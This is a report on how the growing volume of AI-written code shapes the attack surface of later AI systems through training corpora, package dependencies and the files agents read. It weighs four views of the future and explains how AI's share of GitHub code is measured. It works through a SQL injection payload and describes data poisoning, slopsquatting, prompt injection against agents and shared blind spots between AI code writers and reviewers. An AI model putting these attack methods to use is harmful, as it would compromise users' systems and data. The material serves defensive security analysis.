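# How the volume of AI-generated software changes the attack surface for future AI systems

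## How AI-written code reaches later AI systems

AI-generated code is code that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, whether or not a person reviewed it. Some of it comes from assistants that finish a line as a programmer types, and some from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Much of this code becomes public, where other people and programs use it.

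A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to get into it or influence it. For a web shop, these include the login form and the search box. For an AI system, they also include the data its model learned from, the software that runs around the model, and whatever the model reads while it works. AI-generated code can reach later AI systems through each of these three routes. On the training route, public code enters the training data of a later model. On the dependency route, an AI system runs on components and tools that AI helped to write. On the reading route, an agent takes in code, documentation and instruction files during a task.

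### A flawed function

A bug is any fault in a program. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on AI coding tools, also makes this distinction. The Python function below contains a vulnerability. It uses SQL, a language for querying databases, to look up a customer's orders by email address.

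```python
def find_orders(cursor, email):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

For an ordinary address this works. The trouble is that the function pastes whatever it receives between two quotation marks, and the input can contain a quotation mark of its own. Suppose a visitor enters `x' OR 'a'='a` in place of an address. The database then receives this query:

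```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every order in the table. This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry for the flaw, works through the same trick and then a worse one, in which the input ends the query early and adds a command that deletes the records. The repair is one line:

```python
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = %s", (email,))
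```

Here the program sends the query and the address to the database software separately, and the software treats the address as a value, whatever characters it contains. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* warns that manually putting quotation marks around the `%s` brings the vulnerability back. Both versions of the function pass a test that looks up one ordinary customer, so this kind of functional test does not reveal the vulnerability.

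The "CWE" in that entry's name stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. MITRE's *New to CWE* explains that the catalogue exists because developers with very different habits still make the same kinds of mistake. A second register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in real products once they are publicly known, according to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. So `find_orders` is an instance of CWE-89 as soon as somebody writes it, but it may never get a CVE number, and CVE counts miss all the flaws that nobody has found or reported.

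One way to find such flaws is static analysis, which checks code without running it. GitHub's tool CodeQL has a rule for SQL injection. After CodeQL did not flag one user's query string, a reply on GitHub explained that the rule applies only when data that a user controls flows into the string and the string reaches a point where the program executes it as a query. CodeQL would probably not flag `find_orders` on its own, because nothing in those three lines shows where `email` comes from. To raise an alert, it would need another file that passes in a value from a web form.

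Researchers usually measure code security in one of two ways. The security pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model's code shows none of the flaws tested for. Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, such as a thousand lines or a single change.

### The training route

A code model is a language model trained on source code, usually along with ordinary prose. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of the field, describes the stages of training, which begin with pretraining. In this stage, the model receives a stretch of text from its training corpus, the collection of text and code it learns from, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters to make that text slightly more probable. Code models often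 also learn to fill gaps. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers who taught models the programming language Pharo used left-to-right prediction in 25% of cases. In the other 75%, they cut a span out of the middle of a method and had the model restore it from the code on both sides.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests.

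The pretraining objective does not distinguish good code from bad. If a training file uses plus signs to join an email address into a query, training makes the model a little more likely to do the same in similar contexts. Later training stages may or may not weaken this tendency. A reward for passing tests would not weaken it if the tests are like the one above, which both versions of `find_orders` pass.

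The function enters a corpus only if it passes the acceptance filters, meaning any checks, such as compiling, testing or review, that decide which code enters a repository or a training corpus. The best-documented recent example is The Stack v3, which Lozhkov, Larcher, Morlon and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released in 2026. By August 7, 2025, their crawler had saved one snapshot each of 224 million public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The version for training keeps 173 million of them, about 4.9 trillion tokens.

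Suppose a coding agent wrote `find_orders` for a small shop's website, and the owner put the project on GitHub in spring 2025. The project has no licence and no stars, GitHub's mark of approval. The dataset's licence filter excludes files under restrictive licences but keeps files that have none. Other filters drop files with very long lines, too few letters or large blobs of encoded data, and software replaces passwords and email addresses with placeholders. The shop's file passes all the filters. Hugging Face lists no vulnerability check among the processing steps and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

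One of the steps drops files that carry an auto-generation marker in their first five lines. It mainly targets the repetitive output of older tools, and a function written by a language model usually has no such marker. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which describes the unfiltered corpus, says that a related flag for generated files may be unreliable. Another step removes near-duplicates. When files overlap by an estimated 70% or more, the training set keeps only the one from the repository with the most stars. This removes copies of the shop's file, but not the many other files in which someone made the same mistake with different names and different surrounding code. A model would learn more from the repetition of the pattern than from the repetition of the file.

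The snapshot also contains only the code as it stood at the time of the crawl, without earlier versions. It therefore leaves out flaws that the shop had already repaired, but a flaw repaired a week later remains in the dataset for every model that trains on it.

Other teams filter more strictly. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled GitHub for part of its code and kept only repositories with at least 10 stars, which would exclude the shop's code from that part. It also added a ready-made collection of GitHub code, for which it describes licence and duplicate filters but no minimum number of stars. *Seed-Coder* (2025) removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw volume by about 98%, and then used a model to score the quality of the rest. For most languages, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) keeps repositories in which at least a fifth of the code files import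 another file, because it aims to teach how the parts of a project fit together. These rules select for popularity, tidiness and structure. They may remove some insecure code, but `find_orders` parses correctly and reads well, so it could pass all of them if it were in a popular, well-organised project. It is harder to know what the leading commercial labs do because, as Hugging Face points out, most code models learn from data that their makers never release.

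AI-generated code enters training corpora when crawls happen to collect it and when developers add it deliberately. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news account of The Stack v3, reports that a 2025 crawl contains substantial amounts of code that models wrote or helped to write. The training data in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) pairs real code from public repositories with model-written versions of it, including refactorings and translations into other programming languages. A translation of `find_orders` into Java might fix the flaw or preserve it. Training successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones is called recursive training, and it can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality and variety.

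### The dependency route

Programmers write only part of the software they ship. The rest comes in packages, which are ready-made components with a name and a version number. A tool downloads them from a package registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Node.js's *An introduction to the npm package manager* defines a program's dependencies as the packages it needs to work. These packages usually have dependencies of their own, which npm's install command also downloads, so installing one package can bring in code by dozens of people the programmer has never heard of.

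The registries are large and growing quickly. PyPI held 736,344 packages in March 2026, up from 311,063 in 2021, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), an analysis from a project that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer. (Fittingly, its maintainers had Claude, Anthropic's model, draft the post, and then checked it by hand.)

AI systems are built from the same parts. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the company distributes its software for building agents on top of Claude as TypeScript and Python packages. Developers can now also choose from a large supply of add-ons for agents. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and data. piwheels found that "mcp" had become the third most common word in PyPI package names, with 13,420 occurrences. This count doesn't measure how many agents use those packages or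 how much of their code a model wrote.

Suppose the shop's developer turns the order lookup into an MCP package and publishes it. Another retailer installs the package so that its customer-service agent can answer questions about deliveries. A stranger writes to the agent, gives `x' OR 'a'='a` as an email address and asks where the parcel is. The agent passes the text to the tool, which returns every customer's orders, and the agent may then repeat them to the stranger. This can happen even if the agent's model has learned no insecure coding patterns and has never seen the shop's code.

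A flaw of this kind is easier to correct than one in a training corpus, because the developer can publish a new version with the safe query. But each installation stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. Many projects keep a lock file, which records the exact versions in use, and npm follows it when installing dependencies. This protects a project from unexpected changes, but it can also keep a flawed version in use after a fix is published.

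### The reading route

Anthropic's *Overview* describes Claude Code as a coding agent that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent is asked to fix a bug in a login system. It searches for the relevant files, reads several of them, makes coordinated changes and runs the tests. Everything it reads goes into the model's context, the working text from which the model produces its next output. The code therefore influences the model's output immediately, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and by default its influence ends with the session.

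More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a common format for files meant for agents to read. A typical file lists the commands for installing dependencies and running tests, followed by a few style rules. Claude Code can load such a file and can also save its own notes in a memory file. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that memory file, whichever limit comes first, at the start of every session.

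When a developer at the shop asks an agent to add a lookup for refunds, the agent searches the project and finds `find_orders`, which shows how the project queries its database. The agent may still write a safe query, or it may match the existing style and produce a second vulnerable function. If it then saves a note that queries in this project follow the pattern of `find_orders`, later sessions start from that note. Once the developer pushes the vulnerable code to GitHub, the next crawler collects two flawed functions instead of one, so a flaw the agent copied from code it read becomes available as training data for later models.

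### Accidental and planted flaws

The flaw in `find_orders` was accidental, but an attacker can use the same three routes on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in a training corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. On the dependency route, an attacker publishes a malicious package and waits for it to be installed. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours, and now flags new projects whose names look like misspellings of existing ones. Slopsquatting is a newer variant that combines an accidental flaw with a deliberate one, because the attacker registers a package name that models invent by mistake.

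The deliberate attack on the reading route is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a file, code comment or web page as an instruction. As in SQL injection, something supplied as data acts as a command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the values to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of tokens, with no equally clean way to separate them.

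Defences against malicious code can miss code that is vulnerable by mistake. Malware scanners look for hostile behaviour, such as collecting passwords and sending them to an unknown server, and `find_orders` does nothing like that. The corpus behind *EngGPT2* (2026) excludes malicious code, but an honest function with a vulnerability is not malicious. Registries remove malware but have no reason to remove a useful package because one of its queries is unsafe. Reviewers cannot always tell from the code whether a vulnerability is deliberate. An attacker could contribute `find_orders` to a project unchanged, and it would look like an honest mistake.

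More code brings more accidental flaws, whereas a planted flaw needs an attacker to choose a place for it. An accidental flaw does no damage until someone finds it, but finding it can take little work when the same mistake recurs. MITRE records that in 2008 attackers used a single SQL injection string, which worked against many different programs, to compromise a large number of web servers and make their sites deliver malicious code.

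## Four views of what the growth in AI-written code will do

Researchers and security companies disagree about what will happen along these three routes as AI writes more code. Some expect each generation of models to inherit the flaws of the last and make them worse. Others expect the number of flaws per line to stay about the same while the amount of code grows far beyond what anyone can review. A more hopeful group thinks AI will find and repair flaws faster than it adds them. A fourth view is that average flaw rates matter little, because an attacker needs only the few mistakes that many models share. Some authors argue for more than one of these views.

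### Compounding decline

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes the training route as a loop in which each new model learns from code that earlier models wrote. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) had already warned that "today's outputs are likely to become tomorrow's training data", but added that nobody knew how this would affect later models. The training company QA is more alarmed. Its post, which the professional association ISACA published as sponsored content, describes an "AI vulnerability cycle" in which each generation of models repeats and amplifies the insecure patterns of the last.

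The argument depends on models copying flaws, and there is some evidence that they do. Every model tested in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) produced vulnerable code, which the paper interprets as a sign that models reproduce common insecure patterns from their training data. Copying is easier to observe when agents read existing code as they work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents the same tasks alongside secure applications, insecure applications, or none. Every agent wrote less secure code alongside insecure applications than alongside secure ones, and secure applications made the agents' code safer than it was with no application nearby.

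But copying alone doesn't produce a decline. If 10% of the database queries in a corpus are unsafe, and a model trained on it also writes 10% of its queries unsafely, the next corpus is no worse than the last. Flaws compound only if each model writes them more often than they appear in its training data. If, to take an invented figure, each model writes them 1.2 times as often, and every corpus after the first consists only of the previous model's output, the unsafe share of model-written queries is 12% for the first model, 14.4% for the second and 17.3% for the third, and it keeps climbing. If half of each corpus is still human code with 10% of its queries unsafe, that share levels off at 15%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether models amplify flaws and how much human code remains in the mix.

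The case for amplification comes from research on recursive training. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small code model on its own output and found that the results drifted away from code to which the original model assigned high probability. They infer that later models could introduce subtle vulnerabilities and detect fewer flaws, which would matter more as models increasingly review code as well as write it. However, the experiment did not measure how securely the models wrote code or how well they found flaws. Recursive training also tends to remove rare patterns, so models would lose the careful version of a function where it is rare, but might lose the unsafe version where the safe one is already more common.

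Song and colleagues ask whether review can break the loop. If the reviewer is the same model that wrote the code, it may come to approve nearly everything that model is likely to write. They prove that a filter which gives all such code the same score has no effect, because training on the approved code is the same as training on all of it. But they also prove that an AI reviewer whose judgements stay close to those of a sound outside reviewer selects nearly the same training data as the outside reviewer would.

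They conclude that stable recursive training needs outside checks, although models in their experiments declined even with such checks. The experiments measured programming ability, not security. The checks tested whether code compiled and measured its repetitiveness and length, none of which would distinguish the unsafe version of `find_orders` from the safe one.

If this view is right, new models should write less secure code as the AI-written share of their training data rises, and they may also miss more flaws in review. Developers could hide the effect for a while by improving other parts of training.

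### More code at the same quality

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, writes in CyberScoop's *AI-generated code has made security debt a governance problem* that even if AI code is comparable to human code line for line, "the total risk can rise because the volume of change is higher". Security debt means the flaws an organisation has accumulated and not yet fixed.

A team that ships 100 changes a week, one in ten of them containing a vulnerability, can keep up if it repairs twelve vulnerabilities a week. If coding agents raise its output to 1,000 changes a week and nothing else changes, the team will introduce 100 vulnerabilities a week and its backlog will grow by 88. Even if the share of changes with a vulnerability halved, the backlog would grow by 38 a week. To keep up, the team would have to cut that share to about an eighth of its original level or repair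 vulnerabilities about eight times as fast. Wysopal therefore wants security teams to track "risk velocity", meaning how quickly they create risk compared with how quickly they remove it.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the company's tests of AI models. It finds that "the same failure rate now applies to much more code", not that security has collapsed. The tests don't compare models with people, but Sohail Iqbal, Veracode's security chief, said in SecuritySenses' *Cyber Sessions with Sohail Iqbal, CISO at Veracode* (2026) that AI-generated code has a similar vulnerability density to human code while backlogs keep growing.

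Veracode isn't entirely consistent about this. Its *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* calls insecurity "a throughput problem", which is the volume argument again, but also says that AI is quietly making code less secure. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in both claims. The volume argument still holds if repair does lag behind production.

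Unfixed flaws might not pile up if AI speeds up repair as much as it speeds up writing code. Wysopal concedes that AI can help with repair, but says developers who let AI write their code often don't trust it to fix that code without human review, which limits how fast fixes can be made. SRLabs, a security consultancy, adds that language models make security findings easy to produce as well as code. In its audits, almost all AI findings still need an expert to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw and what damage it would do. A team that gets too many such reports may start working to clear them rather than to reduce risk.

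One weakness of the argument is that it treats all lines of code alike. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of changes to 1,000 leading GitHub repositories, found that AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation, refactoring and the routine code that connects components. People still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. A flaw in a test file that never runs on a server is much less useful to an attacker than the same flaw in a login page, so exposure may grow more slowly than the amount of code.

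On this view, backlogs will lengthen and flaws will stay open for longer even if no model gets any worse.

### Self-correction

The optimistic case has several parts, and different people argue for each of them.

One part of this view is that AI code is no worse than human code to begin with. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents and from people. No type of weakness was more common in the agents' combined work than in people's, and two were less common, including passwords and keys written directly into the code. But the agents differed a good deal from one another, so the combined result may not hold for each one.

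People and training also select against insecure code. *AI Code in the Wild* describes humans as security gatekeepers who correct AI-written code, though it also finds that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread further when review is shallow. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), popular coding tools use human ratings of security to train models away from insecure output. Veracode's *Illusion of Control* post, however, asserts that models are almost never rewarded for security. Both claims could be true of different products, and AI companies publish too little about their training to settle the question. The answer matters because a strong reward for secure code could cancel out insecure patterns learned from the corpus.

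The boldest part concerns finding and repairing flaws. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws a general conclusion: "The defects are finite", and defenders will at last be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

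Mozilla argues that lowering the cost of finding flaws reduces attackers' advantage over defenders. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. If only rare human experts can find a certain kind of flaw, an attacker can spend months looking for one, but no defender can afford to search everything that thoroughly. Once a machine can find the same flaws cheaply, defenders can search everything and fix flaws that attackers could otherwise use.

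Other evidence supports this view. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found most of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched about two thirds of those they found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect defence to dominate in the long run, but warn that models able to find and exploit flaws at scale could upset the present balance. Anthropic, which employs them and sells a code-scanning product, expects AI to scan a significant share of the world's code soon.

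In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Users also have to install those patches, and one of the first readers to comment said they had not bothered to update Firefox.

Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender, with staff who work on security full time, while the owner of the small shop in the earlier example has nobody to read a list of findings. Ji and colleagues expected large, well-funded organisations to cope better with the risks of AI code, and such organisations will probably also benefit more from AI repair. Mozilla cautions in a footnote to its post that if AI makes programs too complex for people to understand, flaws could multiply at least as fast as machines find them. Firefox is modular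 and still includes decades of older C++ code, so success there doesn't show that models can clean up large programs written mostly by other models.

If the self-correction view is right, new code will contain fewer flaws, the number of old flaws will fall, and patches will come sooner after flaws are discovered.

### Shared weaknesses

All three of these arguments are about the number of flaws, but an attacker also cares whether the same attack works in many places. If 1,000 shops have one vulnerability each, the vulnerability density is the same whether the flaws are identical or all different. But if 1,000 programmers each made a different mistake, an attacker has to study every shop separately, whereas if one model gave all the shops the same flawed order lookup, the attacker can study one and then attack the rest.

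*AI Code in the Wild* reports something like the second case, with nearly identical insecure templates appearing in unrelated projects. It attributes this to the projects sharing a model rather than a maintainer. Slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that models invent, could also let one attack reach many projects, but only if models repeat those names. Ji and colleagues describe early evidence that some of these names recur across different uses and even different models.

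*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) extends the argument to models that check code. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. If the models that write, defend and test software have something in common, it "is shared as an attack surface too". For instance, poisoned training data could affect all of them at once.

Ghanem expresses the danger of shared errors as a formula. Let b be the chance that the model writing the code introduces a certain kind of flaw in a given task, and let t be the chance that the reviewer misses it there. The probability that a flaw gets past both is

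P(escape) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task. The writer always introduces the flaw in one kind and never in the others, so its average error rate is 10%. The reviewer would miss the flaw in one kind and catch it in the others, so its average miss rate is also 10%. If both fail on the same kind, 10% of tasks end with an undetected flaw, ten times the 1% found by multiplying the averages. If they fail on different kinds, no tasks do.

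The problem predates AI-written code. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that found a similar pattern among coding agents, and work by Goel and colleagues that found models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, code could improve on average while the flaws that remain are shared by more programs.

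Nobody has yet measured whether models fail together across writing, defending and testing software, and Ghanem labels the claim that they do a hypothesis. There is some direct evidence on writing and reviewing. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* had agents review their own vulnerable work, and they identified the flaw in about 70% of cases on average. Measuring how much the shared origin matters would also require knowing how often the agents miss comparable flaws that someone else wrote. Ghanem proposes using checks that fail differently, such as unrelated models, static analysis or mathematical proof.

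People who hold this view expect attacks to cluster around a few names, templates and agent habits, so a falling average would not reassure them.

### Which of these can be true together

The volume argument, which concerns how many flaws there are, is compatible with the shared-weakness argument, which concerns how many targets a single attack can reach. The warning about invented package names in Wysopal's article allows for both.

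Iqbal and *Not All Agents Are Equal* both put AI code roughly level with human code, so the volume and self-correction views disagree mainly about repair. The outcome may vary by project, with Mozilla reducing its stock of flaws while thousands of small projects add to theirs. A worldwide total would then not show whether the software a particular user relies on is gaining or losing flaws.

Compounding decline conflicts most directly with self-correction, which predicts that new models will get better at security rather than worse. Both could still be partly right. The public corpus could deteriorate while the leading labs filter it well and train the bad habits out of their models, leaving the damage mainly with developers who lack the resources to do the same. Decline is also compatible with a flat flaw rate today, because training corpora lag behind the code people are now publishing.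 It would be hard to reconcile with a rate that stays flat or falls over several more generations of models trained on large amounts of AI code.

The self-correction and shared-weakness views can both be true. If AI reviewers remove most flaws but share some blind spots with AI writers, the surviving flaws will disproportionately come from those blind spots. There would be fewer vulnerabilities, but each would work against more targets.

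### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five factual questions.

- How much public code does AI write, and what kind of code is it? The volume argument needs a large amount in places that attackers can reach. Compounding decline needs a large amount in the repositories that training crawls collect, which may be different ones.

- Is AI-written code less secure than human code in real projects? *Not All Agents Are Equal* found no type of weakness over-represented among agents, but *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found more flaws in AI code, concentrated in a few types, and *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also concluded that agent-written code introduces more vulnerabilities. A clear AI disadvantage would undercut the optimists' starting point, while the volume argument would only get stronger.

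- Do attackers actually register the package names that models invent? Models can repeat a name thousands of times without harm if registries block it or no attacker bothers.

- Do models inherit insecure habits from public code, and does later training remove them? Compounding decline depends on inheritance, and on some amplification as well. The volume argument needs neither.

- Are newer models getting better at security? Writing secure code and finding flaws are separate skills, and they may be improving at different speeds. Veracode's 2026 report called the average result for writing flat. By the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, was describing slow progress. Mozilla saw a much faster change in finding flaws, from models that couldn't reason through source code as expert researchers do to one that matched the best of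 them within a few months.

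## How much public code AI writes

Most figures quoted on this subject come from GitHub, and several count different things under the same name. A repository is a project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history, which may affect a single character or a thousand files. Developers usually make commits on their own machines and then push them to GitHub, so one push can carry several commits. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to a project, which accepts the proposal by merging it. None of these units measures the amount of code, since a commit can delete more lines than it adds.

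### Growth on GitHub

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), covers September 2024 to August 2025. It says developers created 121 million repositories and pushed nearly a billion commits in that year, bringing the total to 630 million repositories, 395 million of them public.

In early April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, posted that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Daring Fireball used the apparent 14-fold increase as the title of its post, *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026).

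That multiple is wrong, because the billion is almost certainly a count of pushes. The 2025 report gives the exact figure as 986 million commits, but a separate table gives an average of 82.19 million code pushes a month, which comes to 986 million over twelve months. A follow-up post, GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, uses "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text for the same number. The 2025 report also covers only public activity unless it notes otherwise, and it leaves out the bots that GitHub could identify.

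The next edition, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), came out on October 28, 2026 and has a better baseline. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, *Octoverse* counts 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 30, about 2.7 times the 12.9 billion of the year before. The earlier total works out to about 250 million commits a week, so Daigle's 275 million would be a rise of about a tenth. Daigle was probably counting something narrower.

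| Count | Period | Unit | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 986 million | September 2024 to August 2025 | Pushes, often labelled commits | Public, without identifiable bots |
| 12.9 billion | Year to September 2025 | Commits | Public and private |
| 34.3 billion | Year to September 2026 | Commits | Public and private |
| 17.9 billion | Year to September 2026 | Pushes | Public and private |

Most of the growth came late. In August 2026 GitHub said that commits had doubled in four months, and it blamed a recent outage on the new peak in traffic, as Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported. September alone brought 7.38 billion commits, more than five times as many as September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). (Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* puts the rise at sixfold.)

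Public activity seems to have grown more slowly than the total. Contributions to public projects reached 2.5 billion in the 2026 report, a little more than double the 1.12 billion the year before. GitHub's "contributions" include comments and reviews as well as code, so they are only a rough measure of code growth. Merged pull requests reached 1.3 billion, but as with the commits, this figure isn't comparable to the 2025 report's 518.7 million, which counts only public repositories.

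### The agents' share of pull requests

GitHub estimates that more than 40% of pull requests opened in September 2026 began with a coding agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That is 110 million pull requests in a month, about six times the March number. GitHub says activity picked up around June. It mentions better models, better agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, but doesn't attribute the increase to any one of them.

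Pull requests with no detected agent rose too, perhaps by as much as four fifths in six months. If agents started about 18 million pull requests in March and that was 17% of the total, the remaining 83% came to roughly 90 million. In September the remainder was at most 165 million. People may have been submitting more work of their own, or agents may have been doing part of the work undetected. GitHub describes its figure for agents as a floor because it includes only those it can detect.

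It is also a share of proposals, not of code, since a person may reject the agent's draft or rewrite it before merging. But agents tend to make broader changes. About 87% of agent-started pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. The figure also leaves out work that reaches a project without a pull request, an omission that matters a great deal for some agents.

### Counting by signature

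Researchers outside GitHub have to identify AI's work by the traces it leaves. The largest attempt is *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, June 2026), a census based on World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites. Khosravani and Mockus used snapshots of the archive from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and removed forks (other users' copies of a project) to avoid counting the same work twice.

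The researchers looked for four kinds of trace. The first is an account belonging to the agent. OpenHands, for example, commits under its own account, which can be found by searching for its email address. The second is text in the commit message. The coding service Replit adds "Generated by Replit", which appeared in 385,668 commits in the first snapshot, and Claude Code normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author. The third is a tag on the developer's name, such as the "(aider)" that the tool Aider attaches. The fourth is a configuration file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which shows that someone set up an agent but not what the agent wrote. The researchers checked their search patterns by hand on 495 examples.

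Searching for only one of these traces misses most of the activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's account finds 28,154 commits. Including commit messages in the search raises the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. Aider's configuration file appears in only four projects in the first snapshot, although 355 developers had made 25,215 commits with the tool. The configuration file for Cursor, a popular AI code editor, was in 28,909 projects, but the census could not attribute any commits to Cursor.

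| Agent, October 2025 snapshot | Commits | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | 1,127,201 | 85,739 |
| Claude Code | 850,157 | 17,295 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 7,050 |
| Google Jules | 209,911 | 16,924 |
| OpenAI Codex | 843 | 102 |

Codex looks negligible here, but it is the largest agent in AIDev, a separate collection of 932,791 pull requests by agents, where Claude Code barely appears. A survey of pull requests misses 79% of the projects where the census found Claude Code commits, and a survey of commits misses nearly all of Codex's users. Agents that run in the cloud and open pull requests also seem mainly to build features, while those that commit from a developer's own editor seem mainly to do maintenance. The volume argument requires knowing which parts of a program AI writes, and the answer depends partly on whether a study counts pull requests or commits.

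The census counted 75,000 agent commits in December 2024 and about 320,000 a month by mid-2025. Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound, and the archive doesn't cover private repositories, where most of GitHub's activity takes place. Dividing the mid-2025 count by the roughly one billion commits GitHub was receiving each month would therefore give a misleading share of about 0.03%.

Adoption rates are a different measure again. A study of 128,018 GitHub projects estimated that 22–29% of them were using coding agents in February 2026. That tells us how widespread the tools had become, but a project can adopt an agent and still have people write nearly everything. In the 1,226 established projects that Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, examined, 906 had commits signed by Claude Code, yet those made up only 5% of recent commits. (The sample favours adopters,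 since each project had to have at least one pull request from an agent.)

Counting signatures mostly underestimates how much code AI writes, because signatures are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users turn its attribution off. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases, so a rise or fall in the Copilot count may only reflect a changed setting. Ordinary autocompletion often leaves no trace. The human comparison group also includes some agents' work, since 5% of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human contained an explicit agent identifier.

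These counts can also overstate how much code AI writes. A co-author line shows that a model took part, but the person may have written most of the change. Developers also revise what agents submit. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests needed further changes. Configuration files are even weaker evidence, because only 64% of the projects with Claude's files in the April 2026 snapshot also had commits attributable to Claude.

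### Counting by style

If signatures are unreliable, it would help to recognise AI-written commits without them. In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues tested whether this is possible on 7.8 million commits. They used signatures to label the commits of five agents, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones in projects the detectors had not seen.

The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, which means that, given one random agent commit and one random human commit, it ranks the agent's commit as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time. But in a realistic mix, where agents made 5.9% of commits, at most a third of the commits it flags were made by agents.

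The two results are compatible because human commits are much more common than agent commits. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 60% of agent commits and wrongly flag 7.5% of human ones. Among 10,000 commits, 590 are by agents and 9,410 by people, so the detector would correctly flag 354 agent commits and wrongly flag 706 human ones. Two thirds of its alarms would be false. On a test set split evenly between agents and people, almost nine out of ten of its alarms would be correct, so detectors tested on balanced sets will look much better than they are when most commits are human.

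Agents' commits are recognizable mainly by how much the agents write about their work. In a typical project, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human one. The size of the change also helps distinguish them. When detection uses only the changed code, the AUC falls to 0.716, and it drops substantially further when the commits are of similar size. This makes it hard to filter AI code out of training data, because a corpus such as The Stack v3 has no commit messages or separate changes.

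Style also varies between agents and over time. One detector trained without Claude Code commits scored 0.524 on them, barely better than chance. Another detector's score on Copilot commits fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of them carried a standard message template. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol did about as well as the trained detectors without special training, so the limit doesn't seem to come from the choice of detector.

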